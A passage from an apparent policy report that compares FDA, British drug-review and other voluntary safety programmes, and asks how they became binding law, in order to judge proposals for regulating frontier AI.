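The same act brought cosmetics under federal law without requiring their makers to tell the FDA what they sold. In 1972 the agency set up the Voluntary Cosmetic Registration Program to better estimate which products and ingredients were on the market, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Stops Voluntary Cosmetic Registration Program*. Companies could register their factories and list their products. Congress later made both compulsory in the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act. President Biden signed it on December 29, 2022, as part of a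 large spending act, according to Wyand, Tharp and Satterfield's *Revamping Cosmetics Safety and Regulation*.

The FDA has published figures for both systems, which make it possible to estimate how much the voluntary programme missed. Before the law, 5,176 establishments had been registered and 35,102 products listed. The FDA's *Registration & Listing of Cosmetic Product Facilities and Products* later lists 16,398 facilities and 1,298,361 products under the compulsory system. If these later totals are close to the whole market, the voluntary programme had captured about a third of the facilities and less than 3% of the products. The comparison is rough because the systems and years differ, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of more than a million products.

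The voluntary stage also gave the FDA less to reuse than companies had hoped. The agency stopped taking voluntary submissions in March 2023 while it prepared a new portal. Citeline's *FDA Sunsets VCRP, Will Launch New Portal For Mandatory Cosmetics Registration* (2023) reports that this dismayed many in the industry, who had wanted the old data to be transferred to the new system or at least be kept.

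In the years before the 2022 act, people complained of hair loss from a cleansing conditioner, and the FDA found asbestos in some talc-based make-up, but no single disaster explains the act's timing. The main trade association for large cosmetics companies supported the act, which also overrides state rules on several of the same subjects.

### Engineered crops and seafood

In 1992 the FDA announced that it would regulate foods from genetically engineered plants much like other foods, and it invited developers to consult it before selling them. A developer sends the agency a summary of its safety and nutrition data. If the reviewers are satisfied, the agency replies that it has no further questions, but the developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety. The FDA has long said that, as far as it knows, developers have completed a consultation for every such crop on the US food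 market.

In 2000, corn that regulators had cleared only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, leading to large recalls. In January 2001, two days before George W. Bush became president, the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before marketing a genetically engineered food. His administration never finalised the proposal. Two likely reasons are the political timing and that a duty to notify would have changed little if every developer was already consulting the agency.

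In 2016 Congress passed a labelling law that requires disclosure of bioengineered ingredients in these foods, but ten years later the safety consultation is still voluntary. The dispute over the disclosure rules also continues. DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026) reports that a federal court has struck down the exclusion of highly refined foods in which modified genetic material is no longer detectable, with effect from January 2028.

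Seafood inspection is an older programme. In 1934 Congress amended the 1906 act to let seafood packers request and pay for a government inspector, and shrimp canners were the main early users. The Commerce Department now runs the service, which is still voluntary. Companies that pay for it can use the government's inspection marks, and they do so for commercial reasons, such as satisfying a customer who wants proof of quality.

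Compulsory regulation came separately. In 1995 the FDA issued a rule, in force from 1997, that requires every seafood processor to identify the points in production where a hazard such as a toxin could arise and to monitor them. Officials had tested this method with volunteer companies a few years earlier, and that trial contributed to the rule. But the rule required companies to control their own hazards and keep records, not to hire a government inspector, and the paid inspection service continued alongside it.

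### Ingredients that companies judge safe themselves

The most recent attempt to make a voluntary FDA programme binding concerns food ingredients. In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA approval for new food additives, but exempted substances that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Companies can decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, even a newly manufactured one. In 1997 the FDA proposed a procedure for companies to notify it of these decisions voluntarily. It ran the procedure as a pilot for years, then made it permanent in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016).

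A notice describes the ingredient, how companies make and use it, how much of it people will eat, and the scientific case for its safety. The FDA may reply that it has no questions or that the notice does not adequately support the company's conclusion. A company can also ask the agency to stop evaluating its notice, at present without regulatory consequences. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports that 231 of 1,215 resolved notices, or 19%, ended this way. Companies may withdraw for harmless reasons, such as to gather more data, but withdrawing also lets them avoid an unfavourable answer.

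Other companies never send a notice. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning nonprofit, counted at least 111 chemicals that companies had added to food without informing the FDA, according to *The Trump Administration Wants More Food Ingredient Disclosure* (Semuels, 2026). Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that when he asked the agency how many ingredients were in the food supply, officials did not know and gave estimates from 4,000 to 12,000.

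In March 2025 Kennedy directed the FDA to eliminate the route by which companies market these ingredients without telling the agency. His department announced the resulting proposed rule on August 10, 2026, with public comments open until December 9. In late November it was still a proposal. According to National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. Even if the FDA published the final rule in January 2027, companies would not have to send full notices until about September 2028, some 31 years after the voluntary procedure began.

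The proposed duty is also mild. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* (2026), a company could start selling an ingredient before notifying the FDA, and would have no deadline for doing so. Failure to notify would not automatically make the ingredient illegal, but the FDA would consider it when choosing which substances to investigate. For ingredients already on the market, companies could send a short form without safety data.

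Under the proposal, a developer that had consulted the FDA about an engineered crop would not also have to file a notice, unless the FDA's published record of the consultation called for one. The consultations would stay voluntary. But a developer that relied on the GRAS exemption and skipped the consultation would apparently have to file a notice, so the rule could indirectly put some legal pressure on developers to use a programme that the FDA failed to make mandatory in 2001.

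The FDA may lack the power to require even notices. In 2016 it conceded that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so, though it left open whether it had implied authority. A federal court upheld its decision to keep notices voluntary in 2021. The agency now relies on a general power to make rules for the efficient enforcement of the food and drug law, which the same court had identified as a possible basis. Awkwardly for the FDA, as Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) points out, Congress expressly created a compulsory notification programme in 1997 for substances in food packaging and other materials that touch food, but has never done the same for GRAS ingredients. The FDA had also long maintained that compulsory notices would take too much of its staff's time.

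The FDA's proposal has already helped to stop a state law. On November 20, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made manufacturers report their own GRAS decisions to a state agency. National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (2026) lists the proposal among her reasons. She also cited the cost to the state and objected to the bill's ban on potassium bromate, a flour additive, so she might have vetoed it anyway.

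### Notification and approval

Compulsory duties vary widely in strength. Through registration, a regulator learns which companies and products exist. Through notification, it receives information about a particular product, sometimes including evidence that the product is safe. In both cases the company can sell unless the regulator finds a reason to intervene and has the power and staff to do so. Under approval regulation, the company can't sell until the regulator agrees, so a slow or understaffed regulator holds products back instead of letting them through.

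| Programme | Voluntary from | What companies submit | Position in late 2026 | Years from start to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food colours | 1907 | Dye batches for certification | Compulsory under the 1938 act; approval | 31 |
| Cosmetics | 1972 | Factory registrations and product lists | Compulsory under the 2022 act; registration and listing | 50 |
| Genetically engineered foods | 1992 | Summary of safety and nutrition data | Voluntary; the FDA never finalised its 2001 notification proposal | None after 34 |
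| GRAS ingredients | 1997 | Notice with the case for safety | Voluntary; notification proposed in August 2026 | None after 29 |
| Seafood inspection | 1934 | Premises and products for paid inspection | Voluntary; separate hazard controls compulsory under a 1995 rule | None after 92 |

Only the colours programme came to require approval. A certifiable colour needs both a regulation listing it for its intended use and a certificate for each batch. The FDA says that cosmetics registration is not an approval programme and that a registration number does not indicate approval. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that, at a webinar in October 2026, FDA officials described the GRAS rule as preserving the exemption from premarket approval.

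Notification can be a step towards approval. The FDA wants GRAS notices partly to find ingredients that do not qualify for the exemption and so need approval as food additives. This works because the 1958 law already requires approval for additives. Cosmetics law has no general approval system to which the FDA could send a worrying product.

An industry can also offer notification to avoid approval. Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026) reports that the Council for Responsible Nutrition, which represents supplement companies, supports a registry of GRAS ingredients that would still let companies make their own safety decisions. Thomas Galligan of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argues that notice alone provides "no assurance of safety" and wants the FDA to review every new food chemical before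 sale. If Congress chose the registry, a voluntary programme would become binding, but the pressure for approval might well fade.

Hassabis's plan for AI depends on the voluntary framework becoming a law that requires approval of new models. A law that only required developers to tell CAISI about a new model would fall short of his plan.

### What the programmes that hardened had in common

Disasters explain less about which of these programmes became law than they do about the history of drug approval. The elixir deaths helped the 1938 act through Congress, which benefited the colours programme, although dyes did not cause the deaths. Cosmetics registration became law without a comparable event. The taco shell recalls did not lead to a duty to consult the FDA, but nobody established that the corn had seriously harmed anyone, so the recalls are weak evidence about whether a real disaster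 would have led to one.

Companies' support for a voluntary programme is poor evidence that they will support a law. Dye makers asked for the 1907 regulations and seafood packers wanted their inspection service, but only dye certification became compulsory. Companies that value a government mark because it sets them apart from competitors have little reason to want every competitor to carry it. Large cosmetics companies, by contrast, backed the compulsory version itself, the 2022 act, which also gave them more uniform rules across the states.

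The two programmes that became binding did so through acts of Congress, each as a small part of a much larger bill. The engineered crops proposal and the GRAS proposal came from the FDA alone. An agency rule is easier than a statute for a new administration to abandon and for a company to challenge in court, though the seafood hazard controls, which also came from an agency rule, have lasted since 1997. The GRAS case also suggests that an existing statute can hinder a binding rule, since Congress exempted GRAS ingredients from approval in 1958 and the FDA cannot remove that exemption by itself. The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November 2026 may improve the prospects for a statute, but President Trump can veto one. Gibson Dunn also noted in August that none of the GRAS bills then before Congress had sponsors from both parties.

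A cheap and fairly objective test may matter most for turning a voluntary programme into mandatory approval. A chemist can test a sample to establish what is in a batch of dye, and the government can charge the manufacturer for the work. Deciding whether a new ingredient is safe to eat for decades takes far more evidence and judgement. Under its proposal, the FDA expects about 210 GRAS notices a year and wants to be able to take up to 360 days after filing to review each one, compared with 270 now. Registering a cosmetic involves no safety test, which probably made registration easier to require but also limits how much it protects people.

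Low take-up also seems to make a law more likely, whereas Hassabis's plan assumes that high take-up does. The voluntary cosmetics register missed most products, and the GRAS procedure missed an unknown number of ingredients. In both cases the gaps became an argument for making the programme mandatory. The engineered crops programme had nearly complete participation and stayed voluntary. This fits Wildeford's view that governments codify a practice when too few companies follow it. The colours programme fits Hassabis's view better, because Congress adopted a test that officials had already shown they could run. Low take-up did lead to a law on cosmetics, but only after the register had been incomplete for half a century.

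With five cases and at least as many possible causes, almost any of these explanations could fit by coincidence. The share of programmes that become compulsory is just as uncertain. Two of the five had done so by late 2026, or 40%, but even if the five were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 5% to 85%. The count also depends on the date. In 2021 it would have been one in five, and cosmetics registration would have looked like a good example of a programme that stays voluntary. If the FDA finalises its GRAS rule and the rule survives in court, the count will rise to three in five, but still only one programme will have led to a requirement for approval.

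## Britain's voluntary drug review, 1963 to 1971

Britain is the closest known precedent for a voluntary review that became compulsory approval. From January 1964, drug companies submitted new medicines to an expert committee with no legal power over them. From September 1971, they could not sell a new medicine without a government licence. But ministers were already working towards a law when they announced the committee, so the voluntary scheme may have been a stopgap rather than a cause of the law that replaced it.

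### Thalidomide and the voluntary scheme

The Distillers Company sold thalidomide in Britain from 1958 until late 1961. It marketed the drug as an entirely safe treatment for morning sickness, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*, but a woman who took it early in pregnancy could have a child with missing limbs, damaged eyes or ears, or malformed organs. Special laws covered opiates, antibiotics and a few other groups of drugs, but companies sold most other new medicines entirely on their own responsibility. Social Audit, a consumer research group, quotes the Labour health spokesman Richard Crossman as saying in 1963 that the disaster had alerted Parliament and the public to this.

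In 1962 the government's medical advisers formed a joint sub-committee under Lord Cohen of Birkenhead. That November it "firmly rejected" moving the testing of new drugs from companies to a central authority, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. It later recommended that independent experts should judge whether the companies' own tests were adequate. The government accepted this plan on April 4, 1963. Two members, one of them an MP, dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need.

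Ministers chose Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh, to chair the new Committee on Safety of Drugs. It began work on January 1, 1964, according to Hartley and Maynard's *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development in the UK* (1982). The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the Proprietary Association of Great Britain promised that their members would seek and follow the committee's advice before testing a new drug on patients or selling it.

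### How the committee reviewed a drug

A company submitted a drug to the committee twice, before clinical trials and again before marketing. Mansel-Jones (1971), the committee's medical assessor, described both stages in *Drug Safety Control in the United Kingdom*. Before trials, the company sent its findings on the drug's chemistry, its action in the body and its toxicity in animals, including any sign that it might cause birth defects. Reviewers used these findings to judge the drug's potential benefit in humans and its likely margin of safety.

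If the trials went ahead, the company then submitted the results, and reviewers compared them with the drug's proposed uses. Medicines for long-term use, such as oral contraceptives, also needed further animal tests. The committee employed nine doctors and three pharmacists full-time, and two-thirds of them worked on these applications. Committee members were mostly practising doctors who served part-time.

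In 1965 the health minister told Parliament that how many tests were enough was a matter of medical and scientific judgement. According to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), staff who found a weakness in a submission would telephone the company's medical director without waiting for the next committee meeting. Most of these staff had worked in the industry. Decisions on marketing took less than three months on average.

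The committee could ask for more evidence but could not compel a company to provide it. A company with too little evidence usually withdrew its drug from consideration, "like an outmanoeuvred player in a game of chess", as the medical columnist John Rowan Wilson wrote in *Living with Drugs*.

The committee also watched for harm after a drug went on sale. Under the Yellow Card scheme, which started in 1964, doctors voluntarily reported suspected adverse reactions to the committee's monitoring centre. In 1969 and 1970 they sent 792 reports about products with new active ingredients that the committee had cleared since 1967.

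A company that ignored the committee broke no law. Submissions and decisions were confidential, but the committee could announce that a company had marketed a drug without its clearance or against its advice. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1965), Kenneth Robinson, Labour's health minister from 1964, called that possibility "a very powerful sanction" and named no other penalty.

### Refusals and breaches

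The committee received 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to Hansard (1972). About nine in ten of the 1969 and 1970 submissions were for new versions or mixtures of established drugs. Hansard's *Drugs Committee on Safety* gives the outcomes for this group, and Hansard (1978) gives the outcomes for all new product applications in the first six years of compulsory licensing.

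| Period | System | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Stalled or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Voluntary (established drugs only) | 633 | 31 | 29 | 75 |
| 1970 | Voluntary (established drugs only) | 425 | 55 | 21 | 88 |
| September 1971 to December 1977 | Compulsory licensing | 2,342 | 103 | 850 | 705 |

In 1969 the committee formally refused 4% of these submissions, but about 18% did not win approval, mostly because the company never supplied adequate evidence. Formal refusals stayed rare under the law, at about 3% of the applications that reached an outcome, while companies withdrew about 26%. The low refusal rate of the voluntary years therefore does not show that the committee was lenient. But the comparison is rough, because the voluntary figures leave out about 80 submissions a year for new substances, the ones most like thalidomide.

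Known breaches were few. In the first weeks of 1964 the health ministry found one company that had marketed two new formulations of a standard drug without consulting the committee. By July 1965 the committee had told Robinson of five drugs, from five manufacturers, that appeared to have gone on sale without clearance. Robinson attributed all five to misunderstandings (Hansard, 1965). The committee later cleared three, and the other two were no longer on sale. Robinson declined to name the drugs or the companies, so he did not use the sanction he had praised five months earlier.

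These counts include only the breaches that officials noticed. The committee had no factory inspectors, and it could have missed a small change to an old medicine more easily than a heavily promoted new drug.

In the five years to March 1972, companies also accepted every formal recommendation about products already on sale, including sales restrictions and new warnings. But neither the committee nor its successor formally recommended the complete withdrawal of any of these products during that period. Some companies did withdraw products after informal talks with the committee's staff, though the government kept no precise count. The record shows that companies would accept delay, extra tests and warnings, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have obeyed a public demand to give up a profitable drug.

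### Why companies complied

Wilson thought companies cooperated because they knew that "if the present system breaks down the alternative is legislation", which was the last thing they wanted. The Spectator's 1970 article gave the same explanation. Both pieces appeared in the same magazine and praised the scheme, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

Companies had other reasons to cooperate. Their trade associations had made a public promise, and Robinson said in 1968 that the scheme had the full support of the industry and of the medical and pharmaceutical professions. Doctors decided which medicines to prescribe, so a public warning from respected colleagues could have ruined a new drug. The government-run National Health Service paid for most prescriptions. The industry exported about a third of its output in 1968, according to Hartley and Maynard, so most companies depended heavily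 on British sales.

The years after the Medicines Act offer a rough test of these explanations. The Act became law in October 1968, but licensing did not begin until September 1971. In between, companies could no longer prevent a law by cooperating, and the committee still had no power to compel them. Yet companies sent the committee more submissions in 1969 than in 1968, and only about 10% fewer in 1970.

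Companies therefore cannot have complied only because they feared provoking a law, at least by then. That fear may have mattered more in 1964, when they could still hope to delay or soften one. After 1968 they had a new reason to cooperate, because similar experts would soon be advising on their licences. The test cannot separate that reason from the influence of doctors or the health service.

### A law already in preparation

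The idea of a British drug regulator was much older than the committee. *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored* (Anderson, 2016) recounts that a parliamentary select committee proposed one in 1914, but the government abandoned the plan when war broke out. Hartley and Maynard report that officials were considering the need for legislation when the effects of thalidomide came to light in November 1961. Robinson told the Commons in 1968 that a law had been "gestating for a good 10 years", which would put its origins around 1958.

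When the government accepted the voluntary scheme in April 1963, it said it was already reviewing drug law "with a view to legislation". It argued that a law on such a large subject would take time and that action on drug safety should not wait for it (Hansard, 1963). In its report, as quoted in the Commons, Cohen's sub-committee had called legislation "urgently required" and said that interim measures must not become a justification for delay (Hansard, 1963). The MP who quoted the report was promoting his own bill, which he said Parliament could pass immediately.

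The voluntary scheme therefore did not give ministers the idea of legislating, and they could probably have legislated without it. Wilson said that almost every other country had introduced official controls on new drugs before Britain did. He was probably exaggerating, but the US government had required safety applications since 1938 without first running a voluntary scheme of its own.

The scheme might have delayed the law, because a committee that seemed to be working well must have made legislation less urgent. Nothing in the ministers' statements, however, shows that they held the bill back because the scheme was succeeding. Five and a half years passed between the April 1963 statement and the Medicines Act, and almost three more before licensing began, but the government had predicted a long wait before the committee existed. The Act's breadth may also have slowed the work, since it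 eventually covered factories, wholesalers, pharmacies, advertising and veterinary medicines as well as new drugs, and so may the change of government in 1964.

The scheme had a clearer effect on the law's contents. In Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, Robinson tells MPs that four years of the committee's work had shown the need for a flexible system, and that a bill introduced without this experience "would have been a less good Bill". He had a reason to praise the committee's work, since he was asking doctors and companies to accept the new system. However, the committee itself had said in its annual report for 1965 that the lack of legal powers had not hampered it, but that its arrangements should have a permanent basis in legislation.

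Nearly all companies in Britain seem to have complied, and the government legislated anyway, which Wildeford's account would not predict. Unlike the FDA's consultations on engineered crops, which stayed voluntary, the British scheme began after the government had committed to legislation. That commitment survived two changes of government. The Conservatives started the legal review, Labour passed the Act, and the Conservatives brought licensing into force after returning to office in 1970, although The Spectator urged them to keep the old system and save money.

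### What the Medicines Act kept and what it added

The statutory Committee on Safety of Medicines took over drug review on September 1, 1971. Mansel-Jones wrote that its sub-committees and working structure were much like those of the old committee. The new committee still reviewed drugs before trials, before marketing and after marketing. Dunlop became chairman of the new Medicines Commission, which advised ministers on wider policy. The Yellow Card scheme also continued, but reporting never became a legal duty for doctors, although the rest of the 1964 arrangements became binding.

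The largest change was that companies now needed a certificate for a clinical trial and a licence to sell a new product. Health and agriculture ministers formed the licensing authority, and the committee advised them. The ministers had to consider a medicine's quality and effectiveness as well as its safety. A drug with serious side effects could still get a licence if it treated a more dangerous disease, and a company did not have to show that its product was better than existing ones.

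The law also covered activities that the voluntary scheme had barely touched. Manufacturers and wholesalers needed licences, and advertisements had to match the terms of a product's licence. The government appointed five inspectors as the core of a new inspectorate. Until then, Mansel-Jones noted, nobody had independently checked whether small producers met the official standards they claimed to meet.

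Companies also gained legal protections. The committee had to let an applicant state its case before advising against a licence. The applicant then had 28 days to ask for a hearing from the Medicines Commission. The authority had to give written grounds for refusing a licence, and it could not refuse one because of a medicine's price.

About 36,000 medicines already on sale received "licences of right", which let companies keep selling them without a new review. The government set up a committee to examine them in 1975, following a European directive, and it did not finish until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. By then, approval had been compulsory for new products for almost two decades.

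Submissions fell from about 69 a month in the first eight months of 1971 to about 37 a month in the last four, after licensing began, perhaps because companies had hurried to submit drugs under the old system. But companies later complained that the Act caused delays and pushed research abroad. Hartley and Maynard surveyed major companies in 1980 and found that regulation took up money, staff and time. They even discussed a return to voluntary approval. The industry's trade association had founded their publisher, the Office of Health Economics. Britain kept compulsory licensing, but by 1982 the government had exempted suitable drugs from the clinical trial certificate, which substantially shortened the delays before trials.

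## Seven other industries

Unlike Britain's drug companies in 1964, most industries adopt voluntary standards without a government commitment to legislate. Later events determine what happens to those standards. In electricity, pipelines and cars, governments eventually replaced voluntary standards with binding ones. In nuclear power, aviation and securities dealing, private bodies work alongside or under a law. US safety guidelines for genetic engineering never became general law.

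These cases are well known, which makes them prone to the selection problem. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, scores US federal agencies on five traits to avoid relying on intuition when choosing precedents. The traits include how many restrictions an agency's rules contain, how heavily it fines large companies and how often its rules mention risk assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the FDA all ranked in the top 5%.

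The search therefore gives some independent support for studying finance, nuclear power and aviation. But it ranks agencies by what they do now, and does not consider whether their rules began as voluntary practices. The researchers also tried to measure how much each agency focuses on rare catastrophes, which is probably the trait closest to fears about AI, but they discarded those figures as invalid.

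### The electric grid

In November 1965 a blackout left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. A bill in 1967 would have given a federal commission authority over grid reliability, but Congress did not pass it. The next year the utilities formed their own body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards on matters such as how much generating capacity to hold in reserve and how to respond when a line fails, but it could not fine a utility that ignored them.

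NERC relied on peer pressure for more than three decades. Peer pressure worked more easily while most utilities were regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another. In the 1990s federal policy opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a company that spent money on reliability could be at a disadvantage. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, NERC concluded that its standards needed legal force and asked Congress for a law. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the House did not.

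On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees after a software fault had silenced the control room alarms. About 50 million people lost power. A joint US and Canadian investigation found several violations of NERC's voluntary standards, and its first recommendation was to make them binding. Congress still took two years to do so, mainly because the reliability provisions were part of a much larger energy bill that members disputed for other reasons.

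The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify an organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC and approved 83 of the 107 standards it first submitted. Those 83 became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it does not write the standards itself.

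This is a strong example of hardening, because both the private body and most of its standards survived into the law. It also fits the prediction that competition makes firms want rules that bind their rivals. But industry support was not enough, since NERC spent several years asking for a law that Congress passed only after a much larger blackout. The utilities' decision to form NERC so soon after the failed 1967 bill suggests that the scheme helped to forestall regulation 37 years before it hardened into law.

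### Pipeline cybersecurity

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has also been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. It had the power to issue binding rules but published voluntary guidelines instead, which it last revised substantially in 2018. That December the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. The guidelines asked companies to give such facilities extra protection, so a company that identified none could follow the guidelines without providing any. The TSA's pipeline security staff had at one point shrunk to one full-time position.

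On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east. The company had postponed a voluntary TSA review of its security.

The TSA issued its first compulsory directive less than three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to the government, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines. A second directive in July ordered specific protective measures. Operators complained that some of these were unworkable for industrial equipment, and in 2022 the TSA rewrote the directive to require results and let companies choose the methods. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent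 rule to replace the temporary directives.

The pipeline case comes close to what David Sacks feared for AI testing, because an agency turned guidance into requirements without waiting for Congress. But it could do this only because Congress had given it the power twenty years earlier. The later rewriting also casts doubt on the idea that a voluntary stage produces well-tested rules. Companies had worked with the guidelines for years, but the TSA had so few staff that it had probably learned little about which measures were practical.

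### Carbon dioxide from European cars

In the mid-1990s the European Union aimed to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to reach 140 grams by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. The European Commission accepted the pledge and said it would consider legislation if the carmakers failed. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises.

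Emissions fell quickly at first, then more slowly as buyers chose heavier and more powerful cars. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss its target and announced that it would propose a law. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. The promise applied to the association as a whole, so no individual company had broken it.

A regulation adopted in April 2009 corrected this. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and made it pay for every gram by which its fleet exceeded that target. The average across all manufacturers had to reach 130 grams, and the limit applied fully from 2015. Like the pledge, the law measured the average emissions of new cars in the official laboratory test.

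Manufacturers reached 130 grams two years early. Some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests, because companies had become better at preparing cars for them, and emissions on the road fell by less. Even so, binding targets for each company seem to have worked better than a collective promise.

The pledge probably delayed regulation. The binding limit was weaker than the EU's original goal and came at least five years later. Without the pledge, the Commission might have proposed a law in 1998, but that proposal could well have failed, given how hard carmaking countries, above all Germany, fought over the 2009 regulation. The Commission's warning also mattered, because it had set a number and a date in advance that made the industry's shortfall clear.

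### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. Utilities feared that one more accident could close the whole industry, and a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In December the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

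INPO sends teams of engineers, many borrowed from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and discusses the results at private meetings of chief executives, so a poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of his peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. INPO does not publish the grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's safety reports from the public, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying such information voluntarily.

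INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without getting adequate changes. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the directors of the company that ran the plant that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's advice carried far more weight once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. By contrast, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without comparable inspections or penalties.

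Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one in the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Training, one part of INPO's work, became a legal duty. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training for plant staff. In 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement that endorsed INPO's training accreditation, but it made no rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required something binding, and in 1993 the NRC issued a rule that accepts INPO accreditation as one way to comply. The voluntary programme therefore supplied the method for the rule, after serving for several years as the NRC's reason for not writing one.

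### Aviation regulation came early

In aviation, federal rules largely came before voluntary standards, although Wildeford cites it as an industry whose voluntary standards grew into federal rules. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, when the United States had hardly any passenger airlines. The airlines' main trade association was founded in 1936 and the FAA in 1958.

The act told the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify that aircraft were airworthy, and investigate accidents. Some private standards already existed, such as the pilots' licences the Aero Club of America had issued since before the First World War, but most pilots could legally fly without one. Aircraft makers and investors asked for federal regulation. They thought that as long as anyone could carry passengers in a worn-out military plane, the public would not trust flying and insurers and banks would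 not support it. They also preferred a single federal system to separate state laws. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, backed their request.

The aircraft makers of 1926 wanted approval regulation before they had built a voluntary alternative. This offers some support to AI company leaders who say they want binding rules, but they may not have the same reasons. The aircraft makers had few customers and needed the government to make their product respectable, whereas AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users.

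Later events fit Wildeford's account better. In December 1935 a group of airlines opened a centre at Newark, New Jersey, to keep their planes apart in bad weather. The Commerce Department took over that centre and two others in July 1936, making air traffic control a federal responsibility. In 2007 the FAA began a voluntary trial of safety management systems, in which an airline searches its own operations for hazards and records how it deals with them. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule, which made the systems compulsory for airlines in 2015.

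Voluntary practices have therefore influenced aviation law, sometimes within a few years. But airlines tried them under a regulator that could already ground their planes, so aviation is better evidence that an existing regulator can learn from voluntary programmes than that such programmes lead to the creation of one.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) also examined aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They drew four lessons from each industry, using incident statistics, regulatory documents and experts' assessments, and made five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' expertise and resources. They mainly had in mind the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading laboratories founded,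 and a consortium organised by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

Their conclusion is about whether voluntary work improves safety, not whether it leads to law. INPO's record supports that conclusion. But both industries had government licensing before the voluntary programmes they are best known for, so we can't learn much from either about how such programmes perform when no agency can stop a company from operating. Simpson and colleagues are right to include regulators in their recommendations.

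### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

President Roosevelt signed the Maloney Act on June 25, 1938, the same day as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It dealt with the thousands of brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges, far more than the four-year-old SEC could inspect. Investment bankers had written a code of fair dealing under a New Deal recovery law, and the code had legal force until the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1935. The industry tried to continue the code through a voluntary association while industry leaders worked with the SEC on a replacement.

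The act let brokers form self-regulatory organisations under SEC supervision. These are private bodies that write rules for an industry and discipline those who break them. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman at the time, later described the government's role as keeping a shotgun "behind the door". The brokers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939.

Membership in the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was legally voluntary, but members could give trade discounts only to other members, so a firm that stayed out was at a serious disadvantage. In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers who dealt with the public to join. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

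The SEC's share of the work has grown. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, experience exposed gaps in the private bodies' work, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules and to enforce federal law directly. The Cato Institute calls this gradual shift of authority the "federalization of self-regulation". In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police dealers on its own Nasdaq market, who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The NASD had to separate its regulatory work from running the market.

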